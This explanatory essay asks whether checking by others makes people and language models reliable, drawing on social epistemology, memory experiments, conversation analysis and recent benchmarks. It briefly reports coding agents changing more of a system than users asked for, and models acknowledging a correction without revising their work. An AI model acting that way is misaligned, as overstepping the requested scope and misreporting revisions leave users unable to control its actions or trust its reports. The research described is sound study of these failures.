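# How checking by others makes people reliable, and which checks work for AI systems

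## What the claim says and how a check removes errors

In social verification, others find and correct the errors of a person or system, through a practice such as questioning a speaker or an institution such as a scientific journal. This may explain why a good encyclopedia contains far fewer mistakes than its contributors would make if they recited the same material from memory. Philosophers treat the subject as part of social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another. It now matters in practice because many people put factual questions to language models, AI systems that write text. If checking makes people reliable, it might also make these models reliable.

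The strongest form of the claim is that people are reliable mostly because others check their work, and much less because of their own ability. Someone with an ordinary memory and ordinary biases will publish accurate work at a good newsroom or laboratory, while a cleverer person whose work nobody checks will eventually make mistakes that go unnoticed.

### Where the claim comes from

Reason's *Who Gets To Decide the Truth?*, an extract from a book by the journalist Jonathan Rauch, recounts that John Locke held in 1689 that people must check their claims against the experience and reason of others. Rauch is the claim's best-known popular advocate. In *The Constitution of Knowledge*, Rauch (2018) credits modern knowledge to a community of "critical testers who hunt for each other's errors", in which no one in particular has the last word. He pictures a funnel in which millions of people propose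 hypotheses at the wide end, other people look for faults in them, and the few that survive reach the textbooks. Peer review and replication (repeating a study to see whether its result holds) serve the same purpose as checks and balances in politics.

Rauch states the claim most boldly in his later book, quoted in *The Limits of Liberal Science*, a critical essay in The Bulwark: "the network will correct errors, even if many individuals cling to their mistakes." For this to happen, he says, its members must treat every belief as open to correction, test it against experience, hold each other accountable, and have many diverse viewpoints.

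Rauch (2021) describes this process from the inside in the book's opening chapter, *A Terrible Statement Unless He Gets Away with It*. As a young reporter, he could do nothing alone except write a first draft. Editors and copy-editors went over every sentence, fact-checkers often did too, experts looked at the analysis, and sources warned him away from bad leads. Rauch observes that a lone conspiracy theorist also forms hypotheses and collects facts, but is not a journalist. This is a practitioner's testimony and does not show how many errors each of those people caught.

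A generation earlier, the philosopher John Hardwig had made a more careful argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. A layperson can still hold such beliefs rationally, because they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. Hardwig finds the same structure inside science, in a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or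 the knower in such cases is the community and not any single member.

Depending on others is not the same as checking their work, though, and Hardwig's article raises a problem for the strong claim. He writes that scientists usually trust each other's experiments and repeat one only if it is important and something about it seems fishy.

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, asks what kind of interaction would make such a community's agreement worth having. Data alone never settle which theory is right, on her account, because scientists need background assumptions to connect the two, and an assumption that everybody shares is easy to miss. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), restates her earlier answer: critics with different points of view bring the assumptions into the open, provided that their exchanges are "genuine and mutual checks". She sets four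 conditions for that:

- The community has public forums for criticism.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism, which Longino calls uptake.
- It has publicly recognized standards that make a criticism relevant or irrelevant.
- Intellectual authority is equal enough that power does not decide the outcome and no relevant perspective is missing.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in this sense amounts to agreement among people, judged by the standards of their own context. This matters here because a community can agree on a mistake.

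Alvin Goldman avoids the difficulty by using truth as the standard. His 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*, whose approach he sets out in *Social Epistemology* (Goldman 2009), judges a social practice by whether it leads people to true or false beliefs, which he calls its veritistic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Epistemology*, the book covered testimony, argumentation, science and law, among other domains. Goldman's standard makes the claim testable, because people can compare the number of errors with and without the check.

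### The rival view

A sceptic can accept everything Rauch says about newsrooms and still think he has the explanation backwards. On the sceptic's view, checks work because of what individual checkers know. If none of the editors knows any chemistry, a subtle error in a chemistry article will get through no matter how many of them read it.

Hardwig himself writes that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it. David Hume went further in the eighteenth century. According to Goldman, Hume thought it reasonable to trust what others say only if one has observed for oneself that they are reliable, while his contemporary Thomas Reid thought such trust was reasonable by default. If Hume was right, all trust in what others say depends on individual judgement.

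Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a modern version of the view. He distinguishes between a group reliably passing information along and some of its members understanding the reasons for it. Hila argues that only understanding produces knowledge, and that a group that merely transmits information relies on work somebody did earlier. He classes language models as transmitters.

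Checking a statement is often easier than producing a correct one, but not always. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, notes that some false statements are easy to detect because they violate arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take about as much expertise to detect as to avoid. A crowd of non-experts helps very little with errors of the second kind.

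The rival view also holds that much of the gain people credit to other people may come from written records. Someone who looks up a date in an old diary corrects a faulty memory without anyone else's help, and encyclopedia editors without their documents would have to rely on memory. Little evidence separates the effect of records from the effect of other people. *Impact of take-home messages written into slide presentations delivered during lectures*, a randomized study with medical residents, provides modest support for the idea that writing helps even when nobody checks anything. The residents retained 18% of the take-home messages that also appeared on a slide and 8% of those that the lecturer only spoke, and note-taking roughly doubled the odds of retention. But lecturers may have written up the messages they cared about most, and the lectures in the intervention group did no better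 overall than the others. The study also measured what listeners remembered, not the accuracy of a text that people can consult.

The two views are hard to distinguish because documents and colleagues depend on each other. An editor needs a page to edit, and most records that a lone reader consults are the work of other people. An experiment that gave one person all the documents but no colleagues, and a group of colleagues no documents, would decide between the views by showing which did worse.

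### Unaided recall in a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next word in a stretch of text. A program measures the error in each prediction, and an algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this an enormous number of times, over more text than anyone could read. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. The network no longer has access to the training text, and whatever it retains of that text is stored in the weights.

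To answer a question, the system turns the question into numbers, runs them through the network and gets a probability for every possible next token (a token may be a whole word or part of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model that answers this way without search or documents is answering by unaided recall.

Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. This is the central complaint of *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. A model will usually get a fact right if it occurs thousands of times in the training text, as the capital of France does. An obscure person's birthday may occur only once, and the model can then give a plausible wrong date just as fluently. Kalai and Vempala proved a mathematical version of this, which Gutiérrez summarizes.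 A calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must produce falsehoods about certain arbitrary facts, at a rate that depends on how many such facts appear only once in its training text. Their theorem applies to the model by itself. A system that retrieves documents, or rejects doubtful drafts before anyone sees them, can deliver fewer errors than the model alone.

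A common reply is that people make things up too, which is true. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the similarity is superficial. In his view, set out in *Humans versus Machines*, people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process. He adds that models never check their facts. That was a fair description of models working from their weights alone, but it no longer describes systems that can search.

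But even if the likeness were perfect, the reply would only compare one kind of recall with another and leave open which checks apply to each. A historian's book has been checked against an archive and read by an editor and critical colleagues, while the historian's remarks over dinner have had none of those checks. Comparing the book with a model's unaided answer therefore favors people, and comparing somebody's memory with a model that has a search engine favors the model. Even in a fair comparison, a web page that agrees with the model may be the source of the model's error, because so much of the web went into the training data, as Communications of the ACM points out.

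### Three possible sources of gain

Suppose a reporter writes that a bridge opened in 1932, but it actually opened in 1937. A colleague who remembers the later date may object. The colleague's judgement is independent, meaning that its mistakes do not depend on the reporter's. If the colleague had learned the date from the reporter, their agreement would not be evidence that the date was right.

Or somebody may find the newspaper from the opening day. This is outside evidence, meaning a source, measurement or computation that neither the author nor the checker produces from memory. The reporter could have found the newspaper alone, so the rival view relies on such cases.

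The remaining possibility is accountability, meaning that an author or checker who turns out to be wrong faces consequences. A reporter who expects to be held responsible for errors is more likely to look up a date before filing. The consequences can be severe. Rauch recalls that CNN retracted a story in 2017 and forced out the journalists responsible.

Real practices tend to mix these together, so a measured improvement does not show how much each contributed. Goldman describes a case from forensic science. Most legal jurisdictions in the United States rely on a single laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors want a sample to match the defendant. The economist Roger Koppl and colleagues simulated this situation in a laboratory game and compared one reporting party with three. The error rate was two-thirds lower with three, though this was a game and not a working crime laboratory. The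 extra parties brought extra judgements, and competition between them also changed their incentives, so the improvement cannot be attributed to independent judgement alone or to accountability alone. Goldman adds that real laboratories might have to remain ignorant of each other's findings, since otherwise they could collude.

### A simple model of error removal

Some arithmetic shows why the differences between these sources matter. Suppose that a share *e* of the statements in a text is wrong, and that *k* checkers read it independently, each finding a share *d* of the errors. Suppose also that the author fixes every error found and introduces no new ones. The share of statements still wrong at the end is

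e × (1 − d)ᵏ

The reasoning is that each checker misses a share 1 − d of the errors, and an error survives only if every checker misses it. If 100 of the 1,000 statements in a text (10%) are wrong and each checker finds half of the errors, one checker leaves 50 errors, two leave 25, and three leave 12.5, or 1.25% of the text. These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative, not measured. The strong claim is attractive because, in this example, three mediocre checkers remove seven-eighths of the errors.

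The weak point is the word "independently". Suppose that 30% of the errors are invisible to every checker, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong thing from the same textbook. Keep each checker's average detection at one half. The checkers must then be finding five-sevenths of the visible errors, since 0.5 divided by 0.7 is about 0.71. Three of them leave all 30 of the invisible errors and 1.6 of the 70 visible ones, so about 3.2% of the text is still wrong. Gutiérrez gives the general formula. With *c* for the invisible share of errors and *s* for each checker's detection rate on the rest, the remainder is

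e × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵏ]

| Checkers | Errors left per 1,000 statements, none invisible | Errors left per 1,000 statements, 30% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 30.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30.0 |

The two cases look the same with a single checker, so someone who measures one reviewer's performance and multiplies will badly overestimate what ten reviewers can do. In the right-hand column, no number of similar checkers gets the text below 3% wrong. Gutiérrez concludes that going lower requires shrinking the invisible share itself, with new evidence, tools, formal checks or people with different knowledge. Longino's demand for critics with different viewpoints has the same purpose.

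The uptake she demands also affects how many errors remain. If the author repairs only four of every five errors that the three checkers find, 30 per 1,000 remain even when no errors are invisible to the checkers, nearly as many as with the shared blind spot. Accountability could plausibly make authors repair more of the errors found, as well as making them more careful at the start and checkers more diligent.

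Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose each one flags 5% of the correct statements as errors. A single checker then flags 50 real errors and 45 correct statements. Three checkers together find 87 or 88 of the errors, but if their false alarms are also independent, they flag about 128 of the 900 correct statements too, so only about two in five of the flagged statements are wrong. Someone has to look into every flag, which takes time and can introduce new errors. If the author gives in to one false alarm in ten and changes a correct statement to a wrong one, that adds about 13 errors to the 12.5 that the checkers missed, leaving about twice as many as the formula predicts.

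## Remembering alone and remembering together

If people owe their accuracy to other people, they should be less accurate on their own. Memory is well suited to testing this, because someone who recalls an event alone has no colleagues or documents to help, and psychologists have often compared people who recall the same material alone with people who recall it together.

### One person's memory

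Nobody can verify most memories of everyday life, so researchers have usually tested people on lists of words or pictures. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, staged real events instead. One was a 30-minute audio tour of art and other objects on display at Baycrest, a hospital in Toronto. Two days later, participants told a researcher everything they could remember. The other was a scripted procedure for fitting respiratory masks, which hospital employees had gone through between one month and three years earlier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age*. The researchers split each account into details and checked every verifiable one against what had happened.

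*How accurate is our memory?* (Diamond, 2021) reports that between 93% and 95% of the details participants remembered were correct, though 76% of participants made at least one error. Older people and those who had waited longer remembered less, but what they remembered was just as accurate. The researchers also described the study to about 400 academics, including memory scientists, who predicted that at most about 40% of the details would be correct.

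However, the participants recalled at best only about a quarter of the experience. In Scientific American's *Our Memory Is Even Better Than Experts Thought*, the memory researcher Nicole Rust gives averages of 15% and 22% for the tour.

A second study seems to point the other way. In *Minimal memory for details in real life events*, Misra, Marconi and colleagues (2018) had 19 young adults walk a set route for about an hour, either through the streets of Cambridge, Massachusetts, or inside the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston. Each wore a video camera and an eye tracker. The next day they watched one-second clips and had to say whether each came from their own recording. Half did, and the other half came from someone who had walked the same route on another day. The outdoor walkers were right 55.7% of the time and the museum visitors 63.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

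The two results fit together once one considers what people could do when they were unsure. On the tour, they could leave out anything they did not remember well, and nobody counted the omission as an error. The walkers had to answer yes or no about moments that the researchers had picked. Suppose that somebody remembers a fifth of an hour, is right about 94% of what they remember, and guesses about everything else. Their score on a yes-or-no test would be

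0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

or 59%, which lies between the two scores that Misra and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, since the studies used different events and divided them up differently, and neither gave the same people both tests.

The similarity of the clips mattered too. One outdoor walker had different weather from everyone else and identified more than 90% of his clips from the weather alone, so the researchers excluded him. Misra and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with a similar design, people who had watched a commercial film got over 80% right a day later. The walkers could still say where they had gone and at what time of day.

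Misra and colleagues also repeated some clips without telling the participants. People gave the same answer both times for 78% of the repeated clips outdoors and 75% in the museum. If the two answers were unrelated and each was right 56% of the time, they would agree only about 51% of the time, so the walkers must have been repeating many of their mistakes. They may have remembered their first answer, or the clip may have misled them the same way both times. In either case, asking the same person again was a poor substitute for a second independent judgement.

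The tour is good evidence for the rival view, which attributes accuracy to individuals. The participants got only 5–7% of their verifiable details wrong before anyone checked them, less than the 10% assumed in the earlier worked example. But they achieved this by leaving out at least three-quarters of what happened. An encyclopedia article or police report on the tour would need much of the rest, and its author would have to get it from a document or another person.

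### Leading questions

Diamond limits his conclusion to "clean" conditions, in which nobody feeds the person false information or asks leading questions. The classic evidence on leading questions comes from an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974. They showed students film of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. The study notes *Loftus and Palmer Reconstructive Memory* give the average estimates:

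| Verb in the question | Average estimate (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

A verb could easily sway a guess about speed without changing the memory behind it, so a second experiment looked for a lasting effect. Loftus and Palmer divided 150 students into three groups. One group heard the speed question with "smashed", another heard it with "hit", and the third wasn't asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film had shown none. According to the learning site 1cademy, the students who had heard "smashed" were more than twice as likely to report it.

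Accuracy can also fall over time, despite what the mask-fitting study found. Scientific American cites research on the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which people's memories of verifiable events were 88% correct after one week and 77% after a year. The two studies may differ because people talk and read about an event like that for months, which few do about a mask fitting, but the figures don't establish this.

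### What groups lose

People who reminisce together often feel that they remember more. One person's recollection can prompt another's, which the Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds* calls cross-cuing. A group usually recalls more than one of its members would alone. But to test whether the conversation itself helps, psychologists compare the group with the same number of people who work separately and then pool their answers, counting each item once. If three people working alone list 20 different correct words between them, their pooled score is 20.

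Groups that recall together typically score lower than the pooled answers of the same number of people recalling alone, which psychologists call collaborative inhibition. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combined 185 results from experiments with 19,492 participants. The average difference was 0.54 standard deviations, so a typical pooled group would outscore about 70% of the groups that recalled together. The difference shrank to 0.40 after the researchers corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

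The leading explanation is that people disrupt one another's way of searching their memories. A traveler working alone might recall a list of cities in the order of past trips, but lose their place when a partner starts naming them alphabetically. Laziness seems a less likely cause, because the inhibition persisted in experiments that gave groups more motivation or made members feel more responsible.

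The inhibition was largest among strangers, at 0.75 standard deviations, and smaller among acquaintances, at 0.45. It was not statistically significant among friends or couples. Luo and colleagues suggest that people who know each other well have learned who remembers what. They also found no significant inhibition in pairs of a man and a woman, which the disruption theory does not predict. But all the couples in their data were heterosexual, so the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from the effect of pairing a man with a woman.

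### What groups correct

Most of that research counts how much people recall. Groups do better on false memories. *How Collaboration Reduces Memory Errors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined 64 samples from 38 studies, with 6,225 participants. Groups that recalled together made fewer errors than the pooled answers of people who recalled alone contained, by 0.74 standard deviations, or 0.62 after correction for missing studies. But in the same experiments the groups also recalled fewer correct items, by 0.71 standard deviations. These figures do not measure how many correct items a group loses for each error it avoids, because both are in standard deviations.

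If three people each make a different mistake and someone combines their lists, the result contains all three mistakes. A group that talks can remove some of them. Comparing the combined lists with the group's list is a fair test of discussion against unchecked pooling, but it does not show that a group makes fewer errors than one careful person.

How people talked made a large difference. The reduction in errors was 0.77 standard deviations when members could discuss freely and 0.90 when they had to agree on each answer. When they took turns naming items without discussion, there was no reduction (−0.05). Evidently, people had to be able to object to each other's memories, not just hear them. Taking turns may also push people to answer when they are unsure, much as the yes-or-no test did with the walkers.

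A group could also make fewer errors because its members become cautious and keep doubtful memories to themselves. One study that Sun and colleagues describe gives some evidence for this. People withdrew uncertain answers they had offered, even though the others were willing to keep them, and most of the withdrawn answers were wrong. Clelia Rossi-Arnaud's group in Rome tried to separate caution from correction. Their participants heard a story and then answered misleading questions about it, either alone or in groups of three. When the researchers also counted false suggestions that one member accepted and the others then corrected, the groups' advantage disappeared, at least in the first round of questions, which suggests that the advantage came from correction by others.

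*Positive and negative effects of collaboration on suggestibility and false memory in online groups* (Rossi-Arnaud, Spataro and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the exercise over video calls with 20 groups of three. In half the groups, members worked together; in the other half, they worked alone and had their answers pooled. The story described a robbery, and 15 of the 20 questions about it contained a false detail, such as the wrong surname for a woman called Anna Colucci. The groups that worked together recalled less of the story than the pooled individuals but accepted fewer of the false details. With only ten groups in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

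Objections only help if somebody in the group knows better. To study mistakes that people are likely to share, psychologists use lists of words that all relate to one missing word. After reading "candy", "sugar" and "honey", many people wrongly remember reading "sweet". Arima, Yukihiro and Hattori (2018), in *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory*, gave such lists to 121 Japanese students and tested them individually before and after a group discussion. The students wrongly recognized 53% of the missing words before the discussion and 67% after it. When the researchers had shuffled the words among the lists, the figure rose from 45% to 55%.

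These look like the errors in the earlier model that no number of similar checkers would find, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The groups had to pick out keywords that summed up the lists, which drew their attention to the words missing from them. Also, no comparison group took the test twice without a discussion. Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues used the same type of list and found the opposite, fewer false memories in groups. Results from other experiments also conflict, so it remains unclear when discussion makes a shared false memory worse.

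### How one person's error spreads

In these group experiments, everyone was trying to be right. To test the effect of a mistaken partner, other researchers have a confederate pose as a participant and "remember" things that never appeared. The real participants later report some of those things as their own memories, an effect known as social contagion.

In *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy*, Kensinger, Choi and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment of this kind with 48 participants. Each participant studied 225 pictures with captions, five from each of 45 categories such as funerals, weddings and astronomy. Two days later, they saw the category names and recalled what they could. Half did this alone. The other half took turns over a video call with a partner who was secretly working from the researchers' list. The partner supplied 45 words from the original pictures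 and 45 false ones. After a half-hour break, everyone took a final test alone, judging whether each word had appeared two days before.

Participants accepted 56% of the false words that their partner had supplied, while people who had recalled alone accepted 32% of the same words. But overall, participants with a partner were about as good at telling old words from new ones as those who had worked alone. They recognized 81% of the genuine words, against 75% for those who had worked alone, presumably because half of the words the partner supplied were genuine. They also accepted only 23% of the false words that the partner had not mentioned. The partner changed which mistakes people made much more than how many they made, so a researcher who looked only at total errors would have missed the contagion.

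An error is even more persuasive when several people appear to share it. In *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, Huff, Davis and Meade (2013) showed 72 students photographs of six household scenes, such as a kitchen, for 15 seconds each. The students then read lists that five earlier participants had supposedly written from memory. The researchers had prepared these lists themselves and added objects that were not in the photographs. In a final test, students falsely recalled 6% of such objects if none of the lists had mentioned them, 15% if one had, and 40% if four had.

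If four out of five witnesses mention a toaster, it is reasonable to believe the kitchen contained one. The students' mistake was to go from believing it to remembering it, since the instructions asked for what they had seen in the photographs. They also could not have known that the four lists had a single origin. Meade and Roediger (2002), in *Explorations in the social contagion of memory*, found that the effect persisted even when they warned people that a partner's answers might give them false memories. Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021), in *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, produced the effect in both younger and older adults without a partner in the room, using written cards from a fictional participant.

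Such results have led legal psychologists to recommend that witnesses not talk to one another. *Recounting a Common Experience*, a study of eyewitness pairs, cites a well-known experiment by Fiona Gabbert and colleagues in which 71% of witnesses reported, after a discussion, something they could not have seen. Experiments of this type often show two people different versions of the same event without telling them that the versions differ. Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2021) did this with sober and drunk pairs in *The intoxicated co-witness*. The different versions make contagion easy to detect but rule out correction, because neither person saw the details unique to the other's version. *Recounting a Common Experience* notes that interviewing two witnesses together has produced more accurate testimony when both have seen the same thing.

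### Recalling first and writing it down

One precaution is to have everyone recall the event alone before they hear from anyone else. This preserves correct details that the group would lose by talking first. It is less certain whether it also protects people from false suggestions. In a 1977 experiment, Loftus showed people a green car and later told them it was blue. Those who had already answered a question about its color were less likely to adopt the error. Jason Chan and colleagues have since found the reverse in several studies, perhaps because an early test draws attention to the details that someone later misreports.

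Huff and colleagues tested the precaution by having half of their students write down what they remembered of each scene before reading the planted lists, while the other half did arithmetic. Across three experiments, writing first made no difference to how many false objects the students recalled at the end. But in a further test of where they had come across each object, those who had written first were less likely to say that a false object had been in the photograph.

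Correction by a group also fades. In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits*, people recalled word lists and prose passages either together or alone, then took a test alone after five minutes, two days or a week. Those who had recalled together made fewer errors at first, but not on the later tests. After a week, though, they still remembered the extra correct items they had picked up from one another.

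Both findings make a written record more valuable. The sheet a student fills in before hearing from others still lists what that student remembered, even after the memory has changed. A group's corrected list also keeps its corrections after the members have gone back to their old mistakes. The researchers counted the errors using an even better record, the original photographs, recordings and word lists. The participants did not have these, so they could only check one memory against another.

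## Asking for clarification in conversation

People in the group experiments avoided false memories when they could discuss each answer, but not when they merely took turns. Everyday conversation lets a listener raise a problem almost as soon as it comes up. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, use the term "repair" for signalling and fixing problems with hearing or understanding.

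Suppose Ana tells Ben, "Nadia had a baby boy on Sunday," and Ben misses the name. Ana's sentence is the trouble source. Ben signals the problem by asking "Who?", and Ana supplies the solution: "Nadia, from the bakery." The conversation then resumes. Ben needed no knowledge of his own for this, because he only had to notice that he had missed something and say so.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

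Speakers mostly correct themselves. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) traces this to the fact that speakers get the first chance to fix a slip, in mid-sentence or just after it. Listeners rarely interrupt, and they often wait a little longer than usual before responding, which gives the speaker another chance. Even then, they tend to point out the problem and let the speaker correct it. In one recording, someone says it is about three o'clock. The listener thinks it is earlier, but first asks, "What time is it?" The speaker eventually changes the answer to two and apologizes.

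Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" to mean this pattern of opportunities, regardless of what the people involved want. They noticed that adults seem to correct children more freely, which is an apparent exception.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem, about one every 1.4 minutes. Three types of signal made up most of the cases in every language. The listener can signal a problem without specifying it ("Huh?"), ask for one missing piece ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?").

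Saying "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but the speaker then usually has to repeat everything. People chose the most specific request for clarification they could. The estimated chance that they would use an open request like "Huh?" was 39% in good conditions and 78% when there had been noise. If the first request failed, the next was usually more specific. As a result, the request and the answer together took about as long as the original sentence.

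A repair can confirm that two people understood each other without catching an error, so people catch errors less often than the rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes might suggest. Suppose Ana tells Ben that Nadia had a boy, but the baby is a girl. Ben can ask "She had a boy?", Ana can say yes, and they will understand each other and both be wrong. The mistake comes out only if Ben knows better, perhaps because he has met the baby. Schegloff and colleagues point out that speakers often repair sentences with nothing audibly wrong in them and let real errors pass.

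Asking the speaker to clarify works well for finding out what she meant, because Ana knows better than anyone whom she was talking about. It works less well for checking facts, because her second answer about the baby comes from the same memory as her first. She may well repeat her mistake, as the walkers often did when they saw a clip again.

### Whether models ask

When a request is unclear, a language model can ask about it or guess. Older models nearly always guessed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One of the ambiguous questions was who played Annie, which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but they did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

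Yet when Su and Cardie asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly said yes for 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it. This somewhat overstates the models' ability, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked even less, although a passage that says who played Annie in 1982 can't show which version the user had in mind.

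Newer models ask more, but some ask far more than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test of three models working as agents, which means they used software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The tasks were simulated office jobs with missing information, and the agents could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two typically asked their first question about halfway through, after they had already acted on some guesses.

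AI agents can fail at tasks they could otherwise do because they don't ask for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents with all the information they needed solved 86–91% of database tasks and 64–88% of software tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When agents had to decide when to ask a human, the best model solved only 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. On the software tasks, agents tended to fill the gaps by following common practice, even where it was wrong for the job.

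*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for running computer systems and found that the stakes barely affected how often they changed more than the user had asked for. The rate reached 60–77% on systems that many services share, such as those that control traffic or deployment. Agents did better when the user named the exact target. Software with a built-in way to question the user also helped, because an agent that held back could then ask instead of failing silently.

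### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave things out of their first message and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this. They split each of about 600 complete instructions into pieces. A math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became five short messages, starting with only the question of how long before he is ready for the snowball fight. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

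In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original. Scores fell even though a model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

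Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' good runs on a given task were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered too early, guessed at missing details, and then built on their mistaken answers. A final message repeating everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it achieved with complete instructions.

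*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were oddly passive because they never corrected a wrong assumption. A real person who wanted snowballs and got a packing list would probably correct the model. On this view, the models had the ability but misread what the user meant, and rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clearer recovered much of the loss. This is a good reason to doubt that real conversations go wrong as often as the simulated ones. But the models were still at fault for guessing early, because if they had asked a question, the simulated user would have chosen the next piece of information to suit it.

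*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and also found a drop. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59 on the follow-ups, though these may simply be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models that retrieved documents gave better answers overall but still did worse over several turns, and the best retrieval method lost the most points.

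Models' reliance on their own earlier mistakes seems to explain only a small part of this average loss. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier reply from the model replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, a single bad reply can evidently make a conversation go badly. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them, although most replacements changed nothing. The 64% is probably too high, because trying several replacements per conversation makes it more likely that one will improve the result by chance.

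### Revising after a correction

Repair also requires the speaker to act on the signal. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting and makes the draft sound strategic and upbeat. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem on a failed rollout. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were for the board.

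To measure this, the researchers generated 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding, each with an ambiguous request and a message that cleared it up. They gave the same information to two Google models in different orders and counted how often the final answer did what the user wanted:

| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
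| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

The models did worst when they could settle on an interpretation before the clarification arrived, although Lin and colleagues cannot rule out other effects of order.

They also compared how often the models acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time and revised the work 86.4% of the time. So they acknowledged the correction without revising the work in at least 7.1% of cases and at most 13.6%, the share with no revision. In writing tasks, the models revised more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged (84.0%). Code may be harder to revise because an early assumption shapes the whole structure, while a writer can often change one paragraph without touching the rest.

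Most corrections led to some revision, but it was often inadequate. When the ambiguous request came first, only 24% of the coding tasks succeeded. In a small further test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. The models tested are fairly old, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers, including its own.

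Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a related problem in newer models. For example, a user who has asked for the price of four bags might suggest two instead and then decide against it, so the right answer is still the price of four. They tested such changes on 414 tasks from Laban's collection, with eight models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. It fell to 47.4% when the user suggested a change and dropped it, and to 49.9% when the user went through with it.

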